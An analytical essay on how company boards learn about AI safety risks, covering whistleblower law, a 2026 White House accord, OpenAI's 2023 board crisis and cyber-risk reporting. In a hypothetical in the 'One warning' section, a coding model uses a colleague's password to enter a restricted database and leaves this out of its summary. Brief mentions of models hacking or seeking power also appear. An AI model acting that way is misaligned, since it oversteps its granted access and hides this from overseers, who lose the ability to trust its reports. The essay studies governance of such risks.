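Employees may notice a problem long before evaluators do. Schuett imagines an engineer who is convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal audit would be independent of the research lead and could take the complaint to the board, and the engineer wouldn't have to send sensitive information outside the company. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit doesn't typically play this role.

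California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to let certain employees report dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on what it is doing about the report. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. This sharing rule does not apply to an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing.

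Directors are therefore entitled to these disclosures even if management thinks they are trivial. The Act also requires the company to share the disclosures themselves, so a slide giving only the number of complaints would probably not be enough.

The channel is narrow, though, because it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That may exclude a product engineer who finds a problem by chance. The employee must also believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. The company runs the process, so the first person to read a disclosure may work for the executive it criticises. A board could reduce that problem by having internal audit or an outside law firm receive the disclosures.

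### Auditors under the White House accord and Illinois law

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page agreement that relies on companies to police themselves.

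The accord's four layers closely resemble the three lines with an outside auditor added. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will:

- use internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems;
- have an internal team check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
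- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- designate an independent committee of the board to oversee this work and make sure that the company fixes the problems it reveals.

The committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors. Read literally, this lets safety staff and auditors report to directors without going through the chief executive. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports a looser account that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg gave after the signing. He said boards would independently review the auditors' reports, which they could do even if management received the reports first.

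The White House's AI task force formally adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 it met the companies and set dates for follow-up (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

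A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before the committee's first meeting. Management would then probably choose the auditor and agree the terms, and directors would inherit both. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board safety committees, so they could ask those committees to appoint the auditor.

Illinois requires independent audits from 2028. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary agreement, but whether the audits give directors their own source of information depends on who chooses the auditor and whether the board receives the full report or a summary by management.

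### One warning, followed through each channel

In a hypothetical case, a developer's staff use one of its models to write code. On January 12, an engineer reading the logs sees that the model needed data from a restricted database, found a colleague's password in a file, logged in with it and finished the task. The model's summary of its work didn't mention the password. Nobody was harmed. The research lead changes the password, calls the problem a permissions mistake and closes the ticket. The board's safety committee next meets on March 31.

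| Channel | What has to happen | When a director hears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management's regular report | The research lead, or someone more senior, thinks that the event is important | March 31, or never |
| Chief risk officer | A rule sends every case of a model exceeding its permissions to the risk team, and the risk officer takes it seriously | Within days, if the risk officer can call the committee's chair |
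| Internal audit | The engineer contacts the auditors, or they review closed tickets | Within days of a complaint, or months later in a routine review |
| Outside evaluator hired by the committee | The model does something similar during a test | When the evaluator reports, perhaps before the next release |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator sees the logs or hears about them, and may contact directors | Within days or weeks |
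| Disclosure under SB 53 | The engineer is a covered employee and has grounds that the Act recognises | Within about three months |
| Auditor under the accord or Illinois law | The auditor finds that the controls missed the login, and the report reaches the board | At the next audit report |

The engineer may struggle to use the SB 53 channel. One borrowed password does not obviously show a catastrophic danger, and the company might not have to report the event to the state. The engineer would have better grounds if the developer had promised in its published framework to keep internal models within their permissions, because breaking that promise could violate the Act.

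Now suppose the auditors review 50 closed tickets in February and find four more like this one. A different team handled each, and every team blamed a permissions mistake. No team had much reason to worry about its own case, and a truthful report from any of them would have sounded reassuring. The head of audit calls the committee's chair, who asks management whether the evaluation meant to block unsafe models from internal use would detect this behaviour. Directors would then be asking about a pattern that management had not noticed.

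However, all the auditors' work depends on the logs. If the company's monitoring had not recorded the logins, the auditors would have had no tickets to review. Only an evaluator who gave the model a similar opportunity in a test would have had much chance of finding the problem.

### Capture, friction and missing standards

The people who are supposed to inform directors may come under management's influence. Senior managers often find informal ways to sway an internal audit team, even when it is formally independent. Schuett accepts that this is a constant problem and recommends supplementing internal audit with outside auditors and independent testers. But outside auditors usually want the company to hire them again, so they also have a reason to please management.

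A board can make capture harder by keeping for itself the decisions that managers could use as leverage over its sources of information. Its committee can set the head of audit's pay and budget, decide whether to renew an outside evaluator's contract, and meet both without executives in the room. These powers help only if directors are willing to use them, and directors who have grown close to the chief executive may not be.

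Delay is the drawback that executives are most likely to notice. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the company's methods. He thinks such a delay would be in society's interest and possibly the company's. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example offers only limited support for delay, because investors were reacting to an embarrassing product, and a dangerous model might perform well in a demonstration. Auditors can avoid some of the delay by checking a test's design before the company needs the results for a launch.

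The lack of an agreed standard is harder to deal with. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accepted accounting rules, but AI auditors have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The White House accord doesn't provide them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Instead, it has the companies meet regularly to develop standards. The companies could therefore write fairly easy standards for their own auditors to apply, and directors could mistake a clean report for evidence that a model is safe.

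Schuett agrees that audit methods for frontier AI don't exist yet and that any new ones could quickly become outdated. Few people know both AI and auditing, so he suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. In the meantime, auditors can check whether the company ran every test it promised in its framework, whether the people deciding on a release saw the results beforehand, and whether anyone overrode a failed evaluation. These checks don't require agreement on how to measure a model's danger, but a company could pass all of them and still have used a bad test.

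Too many sources can be a problem, even if each one is good. A part-time director might receive separate reports from the chief risk officer, internal audit, an embedded evaluator and an outside auditor, each with its own terms and definitions of risk. Auditors call the result "assurance fatigue". Schuett recommends that these groups coordinate their work and combine their reports where they can. But whoever writes the combined report decides what to leave out, a power that already worried critics of management's reports. If internal audit writes it, that power at least rests with someone outside management. Directors should still be able to read the original reports, especially when two of them conflict, because even a director with no technical training can notice a conflict and ask about it.

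## The case that the main safeguard must lie outside the company

Auditors, embedded evaluators and staff disclosures can tell directors more, but directors still have to act on what they learn, sometimes against the chief executive's wishes. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley doubt that the public can rely on directors to do this successfully. Both sat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within days. In May 2024 they wrote in *The Economist* that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves and that, in Business Insider's summary, regulation by third parties is necessary to hold them accountable.

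Part of the case for placing the main safeguard outside the company is that directors depend on management for information. Toner has described the chief executive as a board's "main conduit to the company". Auditors and evaluators can give the board more information, but management still controls their access.

The case also rests on the limits of a board's power. A board can legally remove a chief executive, but a frontier AI developer depends on investors for computing power and on researchers whom competitors would gladly hire. If those researchers are ready to leave with the chief executive, the board may have little left to oversee.

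Even a well-informed board could accept a risk that falls mostly on others, because the people a model might harm did not choose the developer's directors and cannot sue them for poor oversight. Public authorities are accountable to those people, at least indirectly.

OpenAI's old board is mainly evidence about information and power, because its directors were already supposed to put the public first.

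### OpenAI's board from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It needed more money for data and computing than a nonprofit could raise, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. According to Lawfare, the board controlled the nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary and was meant to guarantee that it kept to the mission of building AI that benefits everyone.

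McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018. In a video deposition played in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the arrangement because it was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But according to Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony, the arrangement depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed.

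By November 2023 the board had six members, listed in Fan and Nguyen's law journal article on the dismissal. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were executives, while Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent. With only three of the six votes, the independent directors needed at least one executive's vote to remove Altman.

Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had been considering the removal of Altman, its chief executive, for at least a year. In his sworn deposition of October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said it had not been feasible until a series of departures left a majority of directors who were not "obviously friendly with Sam". Until then, he saw no point in proposing any action.

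### What the directors say Altman kept from them

Toner gave her most detailed public account in a TED interview in May 2024, which Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reproduces. She said that Altman had made the board's job difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying. She gave several examples:

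- Nobody told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The directors learned of it on Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund, although he described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.
- On several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change.
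- After Toner co-wrote a research paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI and favour its competitor Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board, made up of staff rather than directors, that reviewed models before release. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch report on testimony in the case, says that GPT-4 reached users in India through Microsoft's Bing search engine before that group had evaluated it. The report calls this one of the red flags that led to Sam Altman's dismissal.

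Futurism reports that Mira Murati testified about a separate episode from her time as chief technology officer. She said Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no.

Some of these complaints are more relevant to dangerous models than others. Ownership of the startup fund was a possible conflict of interest, and the ChatGPT launch would have mattered to almost any board, whatever the product. The safety-review complaints are the most worrying, because they suggest that directors may have relied on a safeguard that staff had bypassed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board cannot accept a release without a required safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. Schizer was a paid expert for Musk and assumed that Musk's lawyers would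 prove their version of the facts.

Toner also said Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case. The directors were judging a pattern of behavior, which was reasonable, but a pattern is harder to prove than one clear lie and harder to explain to someone who hasn't followed it for years.

### How the directors found out

The directors had been trying to improve the board's procedures, but Toner says the decisive information came from two executives in October 2023. The executives said they could not trust Altman and that he was creating a toxic atmosphere. They also sent screenshots. They had not felt comfortable saying any of this before.

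One of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting evidence. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo and, on its first page, accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear".

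The information reached the board late, through executives who had chosen to speak rather than through any reporting system. Critics of management's reports can cite the delay. The directors also learned much more from senior staff, even through informal contact, than they had from the chief executive, which people can cite as a reason to give directors their own sources.

### Five days in November

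On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman and said publicly that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as a director. The directors had told almost nobody except their lawyers beforehand, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. McCauley testified that the directors heard afterwards that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

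Executives soon told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it could be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which that was true, but he did not think this was one of them.

Toner's reported answer makes sense for a nonprofit whose purpose was to benefit humanity, since closing a company could serve that purpose if the company became dangerous enough. But the answer was unlikely to reassure employees whose jobs and shares were at stake.

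That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended quickly when Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Microsoft gave Altman and the staff an alternative to OpenAI. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) recounts that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. Good Morning America (2024) reports that Microsoft then announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. More than 95% of OpenAI's employees asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation, according to Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair. On November 21 the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

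The petition is weaker evidence of trust in Altman than the 95% figure suggests. Toner said that employees heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately. Some expected to make a lot of money from an upcoming sale of employees' shares, some wanted to keep their teams together, and some feared that Altman would retaliate if they opposed him and he returned.

Some people with serious concerns about Altman also backed him. Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, but she supported Altman's return because she believed the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Sarkari Forms reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the petition because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she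 expected to care even less about safety.

Campbell's choice is probably the best evidence that staff can defeat a board. She had reason to want strong oversight, but once Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, supporting the directors looked likely to make AI less safe. A board in that position can lose the support of even those employees who agree with it about the risks.

### The review and the new board's answer

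In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, along with the board's statement of full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

The summary says the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

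Taylor responded to Toner's TED interview by citing these findings and the employees' petition, and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. His statement did not address her specific examples.

The review counts against a popular story that directors discovered a dangerous model and tried to stop it, but neither Toner nor McCauley has claimed this in the statements described here. Their complaint was that they could not believe what Altman told them, and the review is harder to use against that. It found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the board's public explanation, which accused Altman of not being candid, accurately described the directors' reasons.

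The review's distinction between trust and safety is also less sharp than it sounds. Directors who receive inaccurate information about safety reviews may dismiss the chief executive because they no longer trust him, even if they don't believe any particular product is unsafe. But if they can't trust what he tells them, they have lost their main way of finding out whether the next product is unsafe.

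The phrase "did not mandate removal" is also easy to misread. Good Morning America reported it as a finding that the removal wasn't warranted. That is a stronger claim, because a board may have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive even when it doesn't have to.

Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence, because OpenAI never published the full report. Toner and McCauley have complained that employees, the press and the public could not see it. When asked, Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review, but that he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

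The review played little part in the trial. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently. The judge thought that describing the review would require a "mini-trial" about how the firm had done its work, though she did not find fault with the review itself.

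### Whether a better board would have won

The case for outside regulation is stronger if any board that fired Altman would have had to reinstate him. If OpenAI's board had to do so because of its own mistakes, other boards could learn from them.

The directors certainly made mistakes. WilmerHale found that they had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience in "board matters". The directors also misjudged their own company, and Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about losing Altman.

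Some of the evidence was thin. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed review by the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever heard this from Murati and did not ask Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. He also had not spoken to several other people named in the memo, and did not recall discussing with fellow directors whether to do so. He still thinks secondhand knowledge can be useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation".

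Murati's later testimony about the lawyers' supposed clearance supports the memo's general complaint, so the directors' conclusion may have been right even though their evidence was thin. But if they had questioned Kwon and others before dismissing Altman, they could have given employees and Microsoft a documented example that day. Instead, their announcement accused him of a lack of candour without giving any examples.

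The directors didn't ask around because every extra conversation made it more likely that Altman would hear of their plans. An internal audit unit or outside law firm that answered to the independent directors, with a standing right to question staff and read records, might have been able to investigate with less risk because its questions would have been routine. OpenAI's new board created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, and later set up the SSC. A hotline might have brought the executives' complaints to directors earlier, though 52 pages of screenshots from senior colleagues would have been hard to keep anonymous.

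Better preparation might also have won the directors some allies. They could have approached Microsoft, agreed on a successor whom staff respected, and prepared an explanation for employees. But Microsoft might have warned Altman, and Murati, the obvious successor, later supported his return. Microsoft also had $13 billion invested in a company whose staff wanted him back. Good preparation would have improved the directors' chances, but Microsoft could still have hired the people they needed.

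The old board was also unusual in having no large shareholder behind it, and a chief executive with less support from employees would have been easier to remove. Dismissing the chief executive is the most drastic thing a board can do, and employees who would threaten to resign over that might well accept a month's delay to one model. The events of 2023 are therefore weak evidence of whether directors can win a dispute over a release, which a safety committee is more likely to face.

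This board could not rely on its chief executive's reports, learned much of what it knew by chance, and could not uphold its most important decision. Better information and preparation could have fixed part of that. But directors would still need the cooperation of people who can leave, and a legal duty to put the public first did not give them leverage over those people. The case supports this narrower conclusion, not the claim that boards fail in general.

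### The regulator's own information problem

Even if every board is weak, the case for relying mainly on outside safeguards holds only if public authorities would do better. One objection is that a government official is further from the model than a director. The official did not train it, may not understand the tests, and gets much of the evidence from the same managers the board relies on.

Some of Toner's testimony supports this objection. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports Toner saying that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. If developers don't have a reliable test, a regulator can't simply demand the results. *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which Chowdhury wrote a month after the dismissal, argued that companies cannot police themselves and that governments and nonprofits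 would need help to ensure that AI benefits humanity.

Toner would change what outsiders are entitled to know. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), her evidence to a US Senate subcommittee, describes a gap between how people discuss AI inside leading companies and how others discuss it in public. In a TED talk that spring, she had called for companies to share information about what their systems can do and how they manage the risks. OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies* reports that she also wanted outside auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", and suggested collecting reports of AI incidents in the way investigators do after plane crashes.

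These measures would not make AI development a mature science, but they could help uncover facts that require no scientific breakthrough to discover. OpenAI's board lacked many such facts. Someone at the company knew when ChatGPT would launch, who owned the startup fund and whether a model had passed its safety review. A regulator that could demand records and punish false statements could have found out whether the model had passed its review without understanding how it worked.

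A regulator could have made its inquiries openly. OpenAI's directors kept theirs secret because Altman could organise against them, and some employees were afraid to criticise him. A regulator does not need the chief executive's goodwill to keep its position, and employees may find it easier to answer a formal demand than to volunteer a complaint. A regulator could also compare several developers' answers, which no single company's board can do.

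Musk's lawsuit gives some idea of what compulsory questioning can reveal. It produced sworn accounts from Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley that were much more detailed than WilmerHale's published summary. But Sutskever gave his deposition almost two years after the dismissal, and the trial came later still. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). A regulator that worked at that speed would learn about most models long after their release.

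The judge allowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell to give his opinion that governments, like AI companies, have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks. If he is right, a government that wants its country's companies to lead could put pressure on its regulator, much as Microsoft's investment put pressure on OpenAI's board. An agency with a secure budget and a published legal standard would be better able to resist, but would still depend on legislators for both.

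### Calls for outside oversight in 2026

McCauley argued in her testimony that OpenAI's internal failures should lead to stronger government regulation of advanced AI, according to AIChief's *Musk's lawsuit puts OpenAI's safety to the test*. She and Toner had reached the same conclusion in 2024. She said it would be "very suboptimal" for such decisions to come down to one chief executive when the public good was at stake.

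During the trial, the White House was considering a working group of technology executives and government officials that would vet new models for safety before their public release, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), which cited The New York Times. Such a group could have examined a model before directors' mistakes or staff pressure affected the outcome. But a group that includes technology executives is only partly outside the industry it vets, and its review could come after a company had already used the model internally for months. The White House accord that followed in September left oversight mainly to the companies.

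State officials already have some influence over OpenAI because it began as a charity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated its conversion into a public benefit corporation around October 2025. Neither objected, and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California. OpenAI had to negotiate with officials it could not dismiss, and Microsoft was not trying to hire their staff. But attorneys general supervise charities of every kind, and reviewing a restructuring is very different from judging whether a model can hack into a bank. Anthropic was never a charity, so charity law would not give officials comparable leverage over it.

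Outside rules can also strengthen a board. Under a staff-disclosure rule like SB 53's, an executive with the concerns that Sutskever and Murati had in 2023 could bring a qualifying safety complaint to the board without waiting for friendlier directors. The directors would still have to decide how to respond. If an official could independently order a delay, the board's decision would depend less on whether the staff stayed.

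## What boards in other industries learn about technology and cyber risk

Boards outside the AI industry have spent years overseeing cybersecurity, a technical risk that most directors cannot assess for themselves. Attackers hide, the evidence is in logs that only specialists read, and those specialists work for management. The information these boards normally receive is therefore a useful baseline for AI developers. Their directors also have an advantage over directors of AI developers, because security teams have had decades to work out what to measure, while methods for testing dangerous AI capabilities are still new.

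### The cyber report

In a large company, the chief information security officer (CISO), who runs the security team, usually reports to the board on cyber risk. Sometimes the chief information officer, who runs the company's computer systems, does this instead. Often a board committee gets a report every quarter and the full board gets a briefing once or twice a year, with faster notice of serious incidents. Practice varies, and at Marriott the head of internal audit also reported on cyber weaknesses.

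The report often runs to a few slides, with red, amber and green markings. It typically covers:

- incidents, including how many there were, how serious they were and how long the company took to detect and contain them;
- patching, usually as the share of known software flaws that the company fixed by its own deadline;
- audit findings, meaning weaknesses that auditors have identified and that management has or hasn't fixed;
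- ratings, which may be management's or a consultant's score for the whole security programme, or a grade from a firm that scans the company's systems from the internet.

Incident figures cover only what someone detected. SolarWinds reported 94 uses of its incident response process for 2018, which could have meant that attacks were frequent or that staff were good at spotting them. Average detection times can mislead even more. If a company finds nine intruders after ten days each but misses a tenth who has been inside for two years, its reported average is ten days. When it finds the tenth, the average rises to 82 days, and security appears to have become much worse even though it improved that quarter.

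Patching percentages don't show which systems are still exposed. If a company has patched 99% of its 10,000 servers, 100 remain unpatched, and an attacker may need only one. Directors would learn more if they were told whether any of those 100 face the internet or hold customer records. The percentage also leaves out servers the company has forgotten it owns and flaws its scanner doesn't recognise.

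Audit findings are easier for a non-specialist to use, because anyone can ask why a deadline was missed. But a simple count of findings gives an outdated policy document the same weight as an unprotected customer database. Management can also close a finding by writing a new procedure that nobody follows, unless the auditors come back to check.

Cybersecurity ratings summarize a company's security in one number that directors can compare over time or with other companies. A rating firm that scans from the internet can't see who has access to what inside the network, and a score that management gives itself depends on how strictly management grades.

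Many chief information security officers (CISOs) report to the chief information officer, whose department does the patching. A CISO who wants to tell directors that patching is late may first need the person responsible for the delay to approve the slide. A regular private meeting between the committee and the CISO takes little effort and lets the CISO raise anything cut from the final slides.

Nearly all of these measures describe problems the company already knows about. To learn about unknown problems, a board has to ask how hard anyone has looked for them, for example by hiring testers to break in and checking whether the security team notices. An AI developer's count of flagged misbehaviour has the same limitation, because it leaves out misbehaviour that went undetected.

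### What the SEC requires companies to publish

Most public information about how boards oversee cyber risk comes from disclosures that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires of US listed companies. The SEC adopted its current cyber rules in July 2023 by three votes to two, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023).

One part, Item 106, requires an annual description of how the company manages cyber risk. Under eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, a company must describe the board's oversight, name any committee responsible for it and explain how the board or committee learns about the risks. It should also address, where relevant, whether the managers in charge report to the board and whether the company uses outside assessors or auditors. This information goes in the annual report, not the proxy statement,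 according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Risk Management Strategy Governance Incident Disclosure Rules*. Stockholders receive the proxy statement before they vote on directors, so they have to look elsewhere to learn how those directors oversee cyber risk.

The other part covers individual incidents. A company must publish a report within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The deadline therefore depends on the company's own judgment, which may come long after staff discover the intrusion. To limit stalling, the company must make that judgment "without unreasonable delay", a phrase that JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Cybersecurity* contrasts with the stricter "as soon as reasonably practicable" in the original proposal. One example of unreasonable delay, according to JD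 Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk*, is postponing a meeting of the board committee that must decide whether an incident is material.

The SEC (2022) had originally proposed asking for more about boards. Companies would have had to disclose:

- whether any director had cybersecurity expertise, and what it was;
- how often the board discussed cyber risk;
- whether and how the board considered cyber risk in its business strategy, risk management and financial oversight.

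The final rules dropped all three. On expertise, the SEC (2023) explained that managers design and run effective security processes, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy can often oversee them without specialist knowledge. This reasoning is similar to the argument for relying on management's reports.

Dropping the question about frequency arguably deprived outsiders of more information. A company can now name its audit committee and say that the CISO briefs it "regularly" without saying whether that means monthly or yearly. SolarWinds could truthfully have named two committees, even though it had only one documented briefing.

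Even the weaker rules may not last. In April 2026 five banking and finance associations asked the SEC to abolish Item 106 and the incident report. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) argues that the annual disclosures overwhelm investors with immaterial detail and help attackers, who could impersonate the officers that companies name. It also argues that companies now describe their committees, reporting lines and incident plans in much the same words, partly because they copy each other.

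The associations represent companies that bear the cost of the rules, but their point about similar wording weakens the case for using these disclosures as evidence. If every company describes the same arrangements, readers can't tell which boards are well informed. In the letter, the associations also complain that companies may have changed their internal processes to fit the rule. Supporters of board oversight might welcome that if the new processes are good.

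The SEC has reasons to keep some version of the rules, which it adopted after its staff found that earlier guidance had produced insufficient and inconsistent disclosure. But according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), published in November, the agency appears to be reviewing all of Regulation S-K, including Item 106, line by line. Its chair, Paul Atkins, wants to leave corporate governance standards to the states.

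AI has no equivalent of Item 106. SIFMA notes approvingly that Atkins declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risk, reasoning that general rules already cover anything material.

The cyber rules don't fit frontier AI well either. They apply only to listed companies, so they would cover Anthropic after its planned listing but don't cover private developers. They also define an incident as an unauthorised event that endangers the company's own systems or the information on them. The theft of a model from a listed developer would clearly qualify. If the developer's agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, that might not qualify, because the endangered systems would belong to someone else. A finding that a model has reached a capability threshold wouldn't be an incident, although the general rules might require the company to tell investors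 about it.

### Who on the board gets the report

Audit committees usually oversee cyber risk. The accounting firm EY, which studies the filings of the largest US companies, found that 95% of them disclosed in 2024 that at least one board committee oversaw cyber risk, up from 76% in 2018. Audit committees did so at 81% of companies, risk committees at 13% and technology committees at 10%, with some boards using more than one committee. For the broader S&P 500, *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (Risk Management Magazine, 2026) puts the audit committee's share at 75%.

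Arrangements for AI are newer and more varied. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) examines the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies. It reports that 54% disclosed board or committee oversight of AI. Of those, 63% gave the job to a committee, usually audit or technology, and 37% kept it with the full board, which means that only about a third of the S&P 100 named a committee for AI. The share is higher in the Fortune 100, a somewhat different group, where nearly half of boards have delegated AI oversight to a committee, according to JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026).

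Corporate Compliance Insights' *Boards Increasingly Tout AI Expertise* (2025) reports that the number of S&P 500 companies naming a committee to oversee AI more than tripled in 2025. Audit committees were again the most common choice, but they held only about 44% of the committee assignments in EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025). The rest went to risk, technology, compliance, nominating and other committees.

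Smaller companies disclose far less. Of the 3,048 US companies covered by ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), only 245 (8%) disclosed any board-level oversight of AI. Some of the others may have such oversight and not mention it. A sharp rise in disclosure may also partly reflect companies describing what their boards already did. *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) presents the growth in voluntary disclosure as a sign that companies want stakeholders to see their emphasis on oversight, which gives them a reason to describe it generously.

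Most of the companies in these surveys use AI but don't train frontier models. Their directors may worry about a chatbot that leaks customer data or a hiring tool that discriminates. The figures show where boards tend to assign oversight of a new technical risk, but they are poor evidence of how anyone oversees a model that can break into well-defended systems.

Boards often assign cyber oversight to the audit committee, partly because it already exists. It meets often, and its members are used to asking why a problem has not been fixed. If the CISO reports that patching is on schedule and internal audit disagrees, the same directors hear both accounts.

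The main drawback of giving cyber risk to the audit committee is the committee's workload. Its work on financial statements, the outside auditor and legal compliance has fixed deadlines, but cyber briefings mostly don't, so the chair can postpone them when a meeting overruns. A duty written into the committee's charter is harder to skip, yet EY found that audit committees responsible for AI were less likely than other committees to have that responsibility in their charters. Risk Management Magazine also warns that a committee used to looking for risks may neglect how AI affects the company's strategy.

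A risk committee can compare cyber risk with other threats to the company's survival, and at a bank it also hears from a chief risk officer. But comparison requires a common scale, and a chart that puts a software flaw, a bad loan and a lawsuit on the same scale omits most of what makes each one dangerous.

A technology committee gives a board more time for the subject and members who are interested in it. According to EY's *7 questions boards should ask about 2026 proxy season*, 17% of S&P 500 boards now have one, up from 10% in 2018. EY found that the work of these committees differs by industry, often focusing on strategy and investment at financial companies and mainly on cybersecurity at information technology companies. A committee that spends most of its time on promising investments might be slow to treat one of them as a danger, especially at a company whose main product is the technology.

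When the full board oversees technology and cyber risk, every director hears the same report. This matters most when the response is expensive, because the full board normally approves the budget and the strategy. But a full board has many other subjects to cover, and if everyone is responsible, no particular director will call the chief information security officer between meetings to ask what happened to last quarter's problem. If the board delegates the job to a few directors, the others may assume that those directors are handling it.

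Boards can also divide technology oversight among committees. Risk Management Magazine describes an insurance company whose audit and risk committee oversees technology risk, while the finance and investment committee handles digital investments and the corporate development committee handles technology acquisitions. Each committee gets work that suits it, but some risks belong to more than one. If a company with this arrangement bought a competitor with badly protected systems, one committee would handle the deal and another would handle the security problem, possibly after the deal had closed. Marriott took a similar risk when it bought Starwood without specific cyber checks.

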